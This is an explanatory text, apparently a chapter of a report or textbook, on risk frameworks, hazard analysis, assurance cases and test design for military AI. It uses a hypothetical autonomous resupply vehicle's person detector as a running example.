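The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and written for any organization that builds or uses AI. It describes desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

Governing means deciding who is responsible for what, how much risk the organization will tolerate and who can stop the project. Testers need to know who has to act when they report a bad result. Mapping means describing the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect. The map for the resupply vehicle should show, for instance, that its route passes a village market on certain days, so that testers know to stage crowds in their tests.

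Testers do most of their work under the third heading, "measure". They choose metrics, test the system, record how far the results apply beyond the test conditions, and bring in assessors who did not build the model. They also check that the system fails safely in situations it can't handle. Under the "manage" heading, leaders use the results to decide whether to go ahead, which risks to treat first, and how to switch the system off if necessary.

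Applying the framework produces a documented set of risks and decisions. By design, the framework leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organization. It can help the people running the vehicle's program recognize that accepting one failure in 1,000 encounters is a choice somebody has to defend, but it can't determine whether that rate is low enough.

The Pentagon's Risk Management Framework (RMF) concerns cybersecurity. A program describes its system and rates the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. It then selects security controls from a catalog and puts them in place, and assessors check them. A senior official decides whether the remaining security risk is acceptable and, if so, signs an authorization to operate on military networks. In July 2025, the department published a guide to tailoring this process for AI systems (DoD, 2025). That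 September, it announced a five-phase successor to the RMF, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct.

The Pentagon issues this framework but based it on an earlier NIST security framework, which makes it even easier to confuse with NIST's AI framework. Assessments under the two frameworks can reach opposite conclusions about the same vehicle. Security assessors would check whether an enemy could replace the model file with a doctored one. If the file is well protected, the vehicle can get its authorization to operate even though the model fails to detect soldiers in shadow. A contractor's statement that a system "has been through the RMF" is therefore usually not evidence that it stops for people.

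### How mission risk sets the amount of testing

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI calls for a risk-based level-of-test assessment and a mission-based risk assessment. These are meant to set the scope of testing and to describe the risks to users, the program and military operations, in numbers where possible. The manual does not give a formula for turning those risks into a number of test runs, so testers have to use judgment.

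One way to assess risk is to break the mission into steps and ask, for each step, what happens if the AI function fails, how likely that is, and how much the testers already know about it. On a resupply run, failing to stop for a person has the worst consequence, and testers know little about it before the trials begin. Losing the track is more likely but usually only delays the delivery. Reporting arrival to headquarters uses ordinary software that has been in service for years.

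Suppose the budget allows 1,000 runs. If testers divide them equally, each step gets about 333. If the vehicle fails to stop in one encounter out of 200 on average, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 333 encounters is 1 − 0.995³³³, or about 81%. Giving stopping 700 runs instead raises the chance to 97%, but testers then learn less about navigation and very little about the arrival report. That tradeoff is reasonable if they have judged the consequences correctly.

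This assessment covers harms that MIL-STD-882E does not. A late delivery isn't a mishap under the standard, but a platoon that runs out of water may fail its mission or have to retreat. The result of the assessment also depends on the mission. The same vehicle needs far fewer staged encounters with people if it will only work inside a fenced depot, but its program would have to repeat the assessment before sending it through a village.

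The weakness is that testers allocate test runs before they have results. If they underrate a function's risk, they will test it lightly and find few failures, which will seem to confirm their rating. Keeping some runs in reserve until early results are in helps guard against this.

### Ethical principles after the 2026 strategy

The Secretary of Defense adopted the five AI ethical principles in February 2020, and the CDAO released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. The toolkit is a set of worksheets and software tools that a project team works through during design, development and use. The team describes the project and its possible harms and decides who will deal with each harm. The resulting record can serve as evidence in the test plan. Much of the toolkit's structure comes from the NIST framework.

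Testers can use principles this general only when someone turns them into measurements. Under the "equitable" principle, for instance, the department commits to minimizing unintended bias. For the resupply vehicle, testers could compare how often the detector misses soldiers in uniform with how often it misses children or women in long robes. If the training images came mostly from army bases, the difference could be large, and it would be both a safety defect and an ethical one.

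In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that redefined responsible AI. He rejected diversity programs and "social ideology" in AI models, called for contracts to permit any lawful use, and argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. He also set up a body that can waive requirements that do not come from statute, which would include much of the AI test manual.

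The memorandum did not cancel the five principles, so the test plan's ethics item still formally applies, though the department's leaders support it less than they did when the department wrote it. A program that wants to keep the comparison between soldiers and civilians should put it in the safety requirements, where it doesn't depend on how the department interprets "equitable".

### The British approach

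Britain's Ministry of Defence deals with AI and safety in separate documents. *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a Joint Service Publication from November 2024, sets out mandatory directions for the ministry's own organizations. It puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. These resemble the American principles, but the British directive does more to make particular people responsible for applying them. Each of the ministry's main organizations appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project teams assess ethical risk and keep the assessment up to date, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people, up to ministers.

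JSP 936 covers the whole life of an AI system, including data, development, verification and the people who work with it. It doesn't set an acceptable failure rate for a person detector. It relies on the ministry's existing safety rules, which incorporate Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*.

Contractors follow 00-056 when their contract requires it. They identify hazards and estimate risks, as they would under the American standard, but their main product is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Contractors largely choose their own methods. A companion, Defence Standard 00-055, covers software and other programmable parts.

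A safety case does not have to rely on code analysis, which doesn't work for a learned model. The resupply vehicle's maker could argue from track tests, the independent dataset, a laser scanner and a low speed limit, without claiming to have reviewed the model's parameters. The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether the argument is good. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had harmed its preparation.

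The United States and Britain also differ on when to stop reducing a risk. The US standard, MIL-STD-882E, calls for reducing risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. British practice requires risks to be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

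Suppose a thermal camera costs £40,000 per vehicle and would prevent one death for every 100 vehicles over the vehicles' service lives. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, close to the figure in British transport appraisals, the benefit is £20,000 per vehicle. The camera would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British rule, a cost of twice the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the program would have to fit the camera or give a very good reason not to. An American program could cite its budget and ask the appropriate official to accept the risk.

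American researchers Jin and Kapusta (2025) proposed an AI assurance process for the Pentagon that combines risk management with structured arguments, in which claims are backed by evidence. A program could use such an argument alongside the MIL-STD-882E matrix, which would still determine who has to sign off on the risk.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | What it covers | What it requires | What it leaves out |
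|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Harm to people, property and the environment from any military system | Graded hazards, software analysis matched to the danger, and formal acceptance of remaining risk | Methods for learned models; mission failures that hurt nobody |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risks of AI in any organization | Nothing, since it is voluntary; it describes outcomes to aim for | Acceptable levels of risk; military procedures |
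| Pentagon cybersecurity framework | Threats to a system's data and networks | Security controls, an assessment and an authorization to operate | Errors a model makes without an attacker |
| Mission-based risk assessment | Consequences of failure for users and the mission | A justified scope for operational and live-fire testing | A formula for the number of runs; a limit on harm |
| AI ethical principles and toolkit | Responsibility, bias, traceability, reliability and control | Evidence of alignment in the test plan; use of the toolkit itself is voluntary | Numerical thresholds |
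| JSP 936 | AI throughout the UK Ministry of Defence | Named responsible officers, ethical risk assessments and approval at a matching level | Failure rates for particular systems |
| Defence Standard 00-056 | Safety of UK defense systems under contract | Hazard management and a convincing safety case | Prescribed tests for learned models |

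## From hazards to test cases and a safety argument

Engineers can grade a hazard only after someone has identified it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding hazards, including those that arise when every part works as designed. It treats an accident as a loss of control. Analysts study the commands that people and software give, the information behind those commands, and how both can go wrong. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems lists STPA as a method for test planning and divides it into four steps.

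### The four steps on the resupply vehicle

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. A loss can involve anything a stakeholder values, so a failed mission counts. For the resupply vehicle, the losses might be death or injury, damage to the vehicle, and a failed delivery. The team then lists hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss, and turns each into a constraint. "The vehicle is moving toward a person within its stopping distance" becomes "the vehicle must stop before it reaches a person in its path".

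The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the highest authority at the top. The resupply vehicle's diagram has three levels. At the top, a remote supervisor watches a video feed and can send "stop" or "proceed". Below the supervisor, the driving computer receives camera frames and wheel speed, runs the vision model, and applies or releases the brakes. The brakes and motor are at the bottom.

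Drawing the diagram can reveal what testers have misunderstood. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner describe using the method on a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320. Their team thought one device was a controller until the design engineers explained that it was a network switch.

In the third step, the team asks when each command would be unsafe to give, withhold, mistime, or hold for the wrong length of time.

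| How the command goes wrong | "Brake", from the driving computer | "Proceed", from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A person is in the path | The vehicle has stopped for a bush and troops need the water |
| Given | The track is clear, so the delivery is late | A person is still in the path |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Less than 3.1 meters remain at full speed | The command arrives after someone has stepped onto the track |
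| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes release while the person is still there | The command stays in force after the vehicle has passed the bush |

Finally, the team works out why each unsafe command might occur. A controller may have an incorrect model of the situation or follow a bad rule. Suppose the designers made "proceed" switch off automatic braking for three seconds so the vehicle could push past a branch. The vehicle stops for a bush, the supervisor sees a clear track and sends "proceed", and a second later a child steps out from behind the bush while automatic braking is still off.

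If the vehicle accelerates at 1 meter per second squared, it is then moving at 1 meter per second and could stop in under a meter, even with a half-second lag. With braking switched off, it keeps accelerating, and if the child is 3.5 meters from where the vehicle started, it hits the child 1.6 seconds later at about 2.6 meters per second. This happens even though the model detected the child, the brakes were in working order, and the supervisor followed the procedure.

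That scenario and two others give the team three test cases.

| | Case 1: shade | Case 2: frozen camera | Case 3: "proceed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model misses a soldier lying in broken shade | The camera keeps sending its last frame, which shows an empty track | "Proceed" switches off braking for a person who appears later |
| Setup | A dummy lies across the track, visible from 10 meters. The vehicle approaches at 20 kilometers per hour, at several times of day. | Testers feed the computer one repeated frame at 20 kilometers per hour | The vehicle stops for a bush. One second after it sets off again, a dummy slides onto the track 3.5 meters from the starting point. |
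| Pass | The vehicle stops before contact | The vehicle stops within 6 meters of the freeze | The vehicle stops before contact |
| Failed component | The model | The camera | None |

The limit in case 2 allows 2.8 meters for noticing the freeze (half a second of travel) and 3.1 meters for stopping. The vehicle as designed will fail case 3, so the team should change the design before running the test. For instance, "proceed" could cancel only the detection that caused the stop and leave braking on for anything new.

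### A neural network in the cockpit

The best-documented military use of STPA on a learned system concerns the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis done before a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the jet in July 2023. Bowers and Thomas assumed the network could do anything at any time, rather than trying to predict its behavior, and asked whether the safeguards around it would be adequate.

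One safeguard clipped each of the network's commands to a fixed range. But it checked the commands separately, so it would let through unsafe combinations. It also ignored earlier commands, so it would not catch back-and-forth inputs that grew with each swing. A second safeguard switched the network off at set limits of speed and altitude. Testers could not easily change those limits, so they could not test the switch-off without flying to the real ones. The remote pilot's display was a third problem, because "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the network was flying. According to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, even the scripted maneuver for handing the aircraft back to a human introduced new risks.

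The analysis came after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews and took three sessions totaling 11 days, including training. The Department of Defense guidebook reports that the analysis uncovered 50 more safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Those figures show that the earlier reviews missed a lot. They are weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because no second team used another method for the same amount of time. Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook.

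Many of the fixes were procedural because the design was already settled. Bowers and Thomas call some of them "band-aids" and recommend doing the analysis during design.

### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), one of two older, more common methods, works upward from a system's components. Analysts list the ways each component can fail and the effect of each failure. They score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. On ten-point scales, a frozen camera might score 10 × 3 × 7 = 210 and a leaking brake line 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, so the camera gets attention first.

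Analysts build a fault tree by starting with one bad event, called the top event, and splitting it into causes joined by AND or OR until they reach basic events. For the resupply vehicle, the top event is "hits a person in its path". This happens if the brakes fail, OR if the computer does not order braking AND the supervisor does not step in. The computer does not order braking if the model misses the person OR the camera freezes. Minimal cut sets are the smallest sets of basic events that cause the top event. This tree has three: brake failure alone, a missed person with no intervention, and a frozen camera with no intervention.

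A fault tree can also produce a probability. Say the brakes fail in one encounter in a million, the model misses a person in one in 1,000, and the camera freezes in one in 100,000. With 1.2 seconds to react, the supervisor fails to step in nine times out of ten. The chance of a collision per encounter is then about

0.000001 + 0.9 × (0.001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.0009.

Nearly all of it comes from the model, so better brakes would hardly help. The multiplication is valid only if people the model misses are no harder for the supervisor to see than anyone else, which is doubtful at dusk.

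An analyst working through a list of parts would probably not find the problem with "proceed", since no part has failed. A fault tree could include it, but only if somebody had already thought of it. STPA does not give probabilities, so a program that uses it still has to grade the risks separately. McCafferty and Bumgardner found 73 ways the 33 commands they examined could be unsafe, but left component failures to an existing analysis. They report that STPA took much longer than the usual test hazard analysis. They also found that setting probabilities aside helped the team, which stopped dismissing mistakes by assuming an operator would never make them and asked what could lead someone to make them.

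*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared the three methods directly. In Stuttgart, 21 students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

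| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The first row adds up to 100%, so it shows each method's share of all the requirements reported, not the share of real requirements each method caught. By these averages, students found about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but only about 10% more per minute. Each average comes from just three group exercises, done by near-beginners on systems without machine learning. The researchers also sorted the requirements into types based partly on a scheme of Leveson's, which may have favored STPA.

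*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) examines a system closer to the resupply vehicle, automatic emergency braking in cars. It assesses the methods using a theory of why people accept new technology, so its findings bear more on whether engineers will use a method than on how many hazards the method finds. It also discusses combining methods, which makes sense for the resupply vehicle. FMEA suits the vehicle's camera and brakes, STPA suits its commands and supervisor, and a fault tree can show which failures contribute most to the risk.

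### Following a failure, and looking behind it

Case 2 is a simple example of failure-path testing, which the Department of Defense guidebook describes as testing the sequences of events that can lead to an error or an undesired outcome. Testers supply invalid, unexpected or extreme inputs, cut network links and use up memory. They then check whether the system reports the fault, recovers, or at least fails safely. One technique is fuzz testing, which feeds software many malformed inputs.

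When the resupply vehicle's camera freezes, the computer should detect the repeated frame, brake, alert the supervisor and log the fault. Testers can interrupt this sequence at each step, for example by cutting the radio link just as the camera freezes. They can automate these tests and rerun them after every software change. But no team can map every path in a complex system, and some faults do not appear during a test.

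Failure-path testing has a more basic limit for learned models. Error handling starts when software detects an error, but a model that gives a soldier in shade a score of 0.02 has returned a valid number, so the software detects none. Case 1 therefore needs a real or realistically simulated scene with a known right answer.

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI also covers the organizational factors in a failure. It uses a hazard taxonomy that the robotics researcher Missy Cummings adapted from the "Swiss cheese" model of human error, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defense line up. Her layers are oversight, design, maintenance and testing. The guidebook applies them to two crashes involving Cruise self-driving cars. In one, the car dragged a pedestrian, and in the other, it hit an articulated bus.

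| Layer | Weakness found in the Cruise crashes | Possible counterpart on the resupply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The state had no mandatory standards for designing and operating such cars | Nobody with authority has approved the limit of one failure in 1,000 |
| Design | The neural networks could not foresee what would follow when a pedestrian stepped in front of another vehicle | "Proceed" switches off braking |
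| Maintenance | Maps did not show the correct number of lanes | The map does not show a new market |
| Testing | Tests did not cover all safety-critical features across the conditions of use | Nobody has tested a person lying in shade |

The taxonomy is useful for deciding who should fix a problem, since testing cannot keep a map up to date. It is weaker as evidence about causes, because an investigator who knows how a crash ended and looks for a hole in each of four layers will usually find one.

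### A small assurance case

Even if the vehicle passes three tests, someone still has to argue from the results that it is safe enough to field. They make that argument in an assurance case, of which the British safety case is one kind. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a common format in which the top-level claim rests on smaller claims, each with evidence and an argument linking that evidence to the claim. For systems with learned models, the guidebook points to a process called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS).

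For the resupply vehicle, the top claim could be that on the approved track, in daylight and at up to 20 kilometers per hour, the vehicle fails to stop for a person in its path at most once in 1,000 encounters. The argument is that a failure to stop must come from the driving computer, the brakes, the camera or an override, and that the combined failures from all four stay within that limit.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
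|---|---|---|
| The computer orders braking in time | Staged encounters at two sites new to the developer, including case 1 | People on the route look and move like those in the tests |
| The brakes stop the vehicle within 3.1 meters from full speed | Measured stops with a full load on gravel and dirt | The track is not icy |
| The vehicle stops if the camera freezes | Case 2 | Vehicles in service run the software that testers used |
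| "Proceed" leaves braking on for anyone who appears later | Case 3, after the design change | The supervisor has no other way to override the brakes |

The argument applies only where its assumptions hold. On ice, the brakes might slow the vehicle at only 1 meter per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of about 15 meters from full speed. The vehicle would hit a person first visible at 10 meters even if the model recognized the person at once. The argument does not cover icy tracks, so the operating instructions have to prohibit driving on them.

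The hazard analysis also affects whether the supporting claims are enough to establish the top claim. Before the team found the problem with "proceed", it might have written a safety case with only the first three claims, and all three could have been true while the top claim was false.

### The April 2025 framework

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run a whole program around such arguments. Staff of the Pentagon's central AI office worked on it with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Under the framework, the top claim for every system is that it will achieve its "intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" within its defined scope and throughout its life. Harm includes damage to people, property, the environment, society and the mission.

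The work has three phases. To prepare, developers describe the need, the system and its foreseeable misuse, such as a supervisor who presses "proceed" out of habit. They break the top claim into smaller ones and decide what evidence each needs, who will review the case and how they will monitor the system in service. To establish assurance, they repeatedly assess the system, fix the problems they find and check the fixes, until stakeholders review and accept the case. To maintain assurance, they monitor the system, control versions, deal with incidents, and reassess the system regularly and after major changes or signs of an unforeseen risk.

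The main advantage is that a single argument combines the safety, security, legal and performance evidence. Kapusta and colleagues warn that a system can pass separate reviews and still have a danger that none of them covers. For example, people reviewing the resupply vehicle separately might not check whether a printed pattern on a jacket could hide its wearer from the detector.

The framework sets no acceptable level of risk and leaves others to choose methods and assign roles. Its designers expect consistent requirements to speed up fielding, but they give no worked example or trial results to support that. They say programs will need more detail to use the framework in practice.

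### Confidence and confirmation bias

Under the framework, a system is "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and accept the case for it. But that confidence can be misplaced, since a team whose job is to argue that a vehicle is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and dismiss bad results as flukes. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case suffered from much the same assumption that the aircraft was safe.

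Starting from losses helps somewhat. McCafferty and Bumgardner claim that it keeps a team from using the analysis to argue that a test plan is safe. Their claim seems too strong, because the team still chooses which scenarios to write down.

Confidence is also hard to measure. If engineers are 95% sure of each of the four smaller claims, and their doubts are independent, they should be about 81% (0.95⁴) sure that all four are true. If the same hidden flaw would make all four false, the figure could be as high as 95%. With ten claims, it could be anywhere from 50%, if no two claims can be false together, to 95%. The original 95% is usually somebody's judgment, so these figures are less precise than they look. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence is difficult to assess and gives no formula.

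Defenders of assurance cases have three replies. One is independent challenge, in which someone outside the program tries to find flaws in the argument. The 2025 framework requires a review, but it has developers set the procedures in advance and does not require the reviewers to be independent. A program could close that gap by letting the test organization choose the reviewers and by giving them every failed run as well as the summary.

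Another reply is to write the doubts into the safety argument. The Department of Defense guidebook calls them "defeaters" and asks teams to answer each one. For the resupply vehicle, one doubt is that supervisors were more alert during the trials because testers were watching. The program could answer it by reviewing recordings from ordinary shifts. Another doubt is that the tests included few people in shade. If the program can't do more runs, it can restrict the vehicle to open ground, which makes the claim narrower but better supported. Teams might list only the doubts they can answer, so reviewers need the right to add their own. Deciding before a test which result would disprove a claim also helps. For example, if the vehicle hits the dummy even once in case 3, the fourth claim is false.

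Finally, a team can update the safety case after each change if it has recorded which version of each part the evidence came from. Retraining the person detector leaves the measured stopping distances valid, but the first claim loses its main support until testers repeat the staged encounters. If the vehicle carries a heavier load, the detection results remain valid, but testers have to measure the stopping distance again. Kapusta and colleagues count retraining as a modification that developers must manage, but a full reassessment is compulsory only after "major" changes. The plan for the resupply vehicle should therefore classify any retraining of the person detector as major in advance, so that deadline pressure doesn't influence the decision.

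## Testing for rare and worst-case failures

The resupply vehicle's safety argument is based on staged encounters, which are a tiny sample of what the vehicle will meet in service. How testers should choose those encounters depends on whether they want to estimate average performance or find the worst failures.

### Design of experiments

In design of experiments, testers change several conditions at once in a planned pattern. Suppose they want to know how speed, load and surface affect a vehicle's stopping distance, and they test every combination of two settings for each, which takes 2³, or eight, runs. Four runs are at high speed and four at low speed, and the difference between the average stopping distances of the two groups is the effect of speed. The same eight runs also give the effects of load and surface.

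Changing one condition at a time would take 16 runs to get equally precise answers, with four at a baseline and four for each of the three changes. It would also miss interactions, such as a heavy load adding more stopping distance on gravel than on tarmac. Testers run the eight combinations in random order so that they don't mistake the effect of brakes warming up over the day for an effect of load.

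Testers then fit an equation to the results and use it to predict the conditions in between. For the person detector, suppose they place a dummy at 10 and 30 meters in bright and dim light, and get average scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.75. The equation predicts 0.85 at 20 meters in medium light, and a check there gives 0.84. These five results don't rule out a score of 0.1 at 17 meters in broken shade. More test points would leave smaller gaps. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on AI, learned models may need points that are denser and more widely spread than standard designs provide.

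Results can be much worse outside the tested conditions. In 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental Air Force target-recognition model. Its initial data came from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from nearly overhead. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the model was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence was about 90%. Because the sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed at once, the result doesn't show which change caused the errors.

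### Covering combinations

Combinatorial testing makes sure that each chosen combination of conditions appears in at least one test. Testing all 1,024 (4⁵) combinations of five factors with four settings each would take about 171 hours at ten minutes a run. The 16 tests below take under three hours and cover every pair of settings from different factors. Each cell is one test and gives the person's posture, clothing and background.

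| Light | Clear | Dust | Rain | Falling snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | Standing, camouflage, bare ground | Walking, dark, grass | Crouching, white, bushes | Lying, bright, wall |
| Low sun | Walking, white, wall | Standing, bright, bushes | Lying, camouflage, grass | Crouching, dark, bare ground |
| Dusk | Crouching, bright, grass | Lying, white, bare ground | Standing, dark, wall | Walking, camouflage, bushes |
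| Night | Lying, dark, bushes | Crouching, camouflage, wall | Walking, bright, bare ground | Standing, white, grass |

Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, so there are 160 combinations to cover. Each test covers ten, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests. These 16 tests cover each combination exactly once.

The 16 tests never include a person in white lying down in falling snow, who may be the hardest of all to see. They do include a person in white lying down in dust, one in white standing in snow, and one in bright clothing lying down in snow. They cover only 160 of the 640 three-way combinations, and covering all 640 takes 64 tests.

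A single run per pair is also weak evidence. If the vehicle fails to stop for one in 20 people lying in rain, a single test of that pair will pass 95% of the time. The table also omits any factor that nobody listed, such as mud on the lens. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which applies the method to models that answer questions about images, similarly notes that the guarantee depends on how testers divide the problem into factors.

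Some combinations may be impossible to stage. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which constraints rule out two of 36 combinations. Testers who delete an impossible test from the table lose ten pairs, so they need replacement tests that cover the pairs that are still possible. If time may run out, they should first run the tests most likely to reveal failures.

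Evaluators can also compare two datasets by the pairs each contains. Suppose video from the vehicle's planned route contains 120 of the 160 pairs, and the training data lacks 30 of those. A quarter of the pairs on the route are new to the model. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) used such differences to predict how a model trained on one dataset would perform on another. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used coverage to select handwritten digits that made harder tests for a model. Pentagon-sponsored researchers have since turned code from Project Maven, a military image-analysis program, into CODEX, a tool that makes these measurements, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation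 for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024).

Measuring coverage helps find gaps, but high coverage doesn't show that a model is safe. Some researchers have measured coverage by counting how many of a model's artificial neurons a set of tests activates. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that raising this number doesn't reliably find more defects, and instead judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) objects that coverage criteria ignore the statistical nature of a learned model. For the resupply vehicle, a rare pair counts as much toward coverage as one that occurs on every trip, although they contribute very differently to the risk.

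### Searching for failures

Other methods search for failures directly. They differ in the inputs they give the system and in how testers can tell that it failed.

| Method | Input | Sign of failure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | Encounters chosen using the results of earlier ones, usually in simulation | The vehicle breaks a rule set in advance, such as "no contact with a person" | Failures that the simulator cannot produce or the search never reaches |
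| Boundary testing | Conditions near the point where the vehicle starts to fail | The result flips, or the score changes sharply, between neighboring tests | Pockets of failure well inside the range that looks safe |
| Metamorphic testing | An image and an altered copy | The two answers break an expected relation; for example, the detector loses a person when testers mirror the image | Errors that affect both images equally |
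| Differential testing | The same image, given to two or more models | The models disagree | Errors that the models share |
| Fuzz testing | Random, malformed or extreme data | The software crashes, freezes or fails to report the fault | Ordinary images that get a wrong but valid answer |

Adaptive stress testing is an adaptive search for the most likely failures. As *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it, a program trained by reinforcement learning acts as an adversary and chooses disturbances one step at a time. The simulator computes the result and reports any failure. The program earns a higher reward for more probable failures. An earlier team used the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely flight paths that ended in a midair collision.

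Suppose the resupply vehicle hits someone in simulation when the sun is low (20% of trips), dust blows across the camera (5%) and the person hesitates (10%). If these conditions are independent, they coincide in 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, encounters. Another collision requires a fault that occurs once in 100,000 encounters. The search ranks the first collision higher, and it is usually the better one to fix. The ranking depends on the probabilities testers supplied, and if dust and low sun tend to occur together, one in 1,000 is too low.

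Testers need a separate, representative sample of runs to estimate how often the vehicle hits people. If a search finds 50 collisions in 200 runs, the failure rate can't be taken as 25%, because the search program was designed to cause collisions.

Adaptive methods also help when runs are expensive. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found that tests of AI-enabled electronic warfare systems usually last a few weeks and allow only a couple of thousand runs. It recommends starting with a sparse set of points and adding more where the system's errors or variability are greatest. Researchers still have to work out when such a test should stop.

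Boundary testing can quickly narrow down the point where a system starts to fail. If the vehicle stops for a dummy at 40 lux but not at 8 lux, testers try 24, then halve the remaining gap each time. Five tests cut the uncertainty from 32 lux to 1. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends tools that search simulations for regions where behavior changes quickly, partly to pick conditions for live tests. But halving the gap can miss other boundaries. The vehicle might also fail at 60 lux, where the detector misclassifies a person's shadow as a rut.

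A system that passes a hard test can still fail an easier one, though testers often assume otherwise. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined eight autopilots in simulation and found that each sometimes handled a dangerous situation but failed in a similar, less dangerous one. For the resupply vehicle, stopping for someone first visible at 10 meters therefore does not prove that it will stop for someone first visible at 15. Testers have to include some easy cases, even though that leaves fewer runs for hard ones.

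Metamorphic and differential testing are useful when nobody has labeled the right answers. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) calls the lack of dependable pass or fail criteria the main obstacle to testing autonomous systems, and combines the two methods. A team could run a million unlabeled frames through the resupply vehicle's old and new detectors and have reviewers look only at the disagreements. If each detector misses 2% of the people in the frames, and half of those misses are the same, the comparison will never flag the 1% that both detectors miss. Shared misses are likely to be numerous when both detectors learned from the same images.

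### Simulation and its validation

Most searches for rare or worst-case failures need far more runs than are possible on a test track, so military testers combine live, virtual and constructive testing. A live test uses the real vehicle in a real place. A virtual test usually puts a real person, such as the remote supervisor, in charge of a simulated vehicle. A constructive test simulates everything in software, including the people.

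The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems advises starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures. The resupply vehicle's testers might run 100,000 constructive encounters, give supervisors the worst 500 to handle from a console, and stage 50 on a track with dummies. They could also combine methods in a single run, with the real vehicle driving down an empty track while a computer adds a child to its camera images. This would test the real brakes on real gravel without endangering anyone, but the child would look only as realistic as the graphics allowed.

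Before relying on a simulation, testers validate it by comparing its predictions with live results. An official can then accredit it, which means approving it for a specific use. The guidebook says testers should compare variability as well as averages. Suppose the stopping distance from full speed averages 3.1 meters in both live tests and simulation, but the standard deviation is 0.2 meters in live tests and 0.05 meters in simulation. If both follow a normal distribution, about 2% of live stops will exceed 3.5 meters, but almost no simulated ones will.

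Validation is harder for the detector because the comparison has to match individual encounters as well as totals. If testers recreate 200 live encounters in the simulator and the vehicle fails ten times in each version, both failure rates are 5%. But if only two of those failures occur in the same encounters, eight of the simulator's ten failures did not happen on the track, and engineers who rely on the simulator may spend months fixing the wrong ones.

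A simulator accredited for conventional software may not suit a learned model. Conventional driving software might need only the position and speed of each object, so it wouldn't matter if every simulated soldier had the same boots or if shadows had unnaturally sharp edges. Either could affect a vision model, as could simulated images that arrive a few milliseconds early. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI says existing simulations will probably need new validation and accreditation for AI. It adds that tests may miss important failures unless they run the system's real software on its intended processor.

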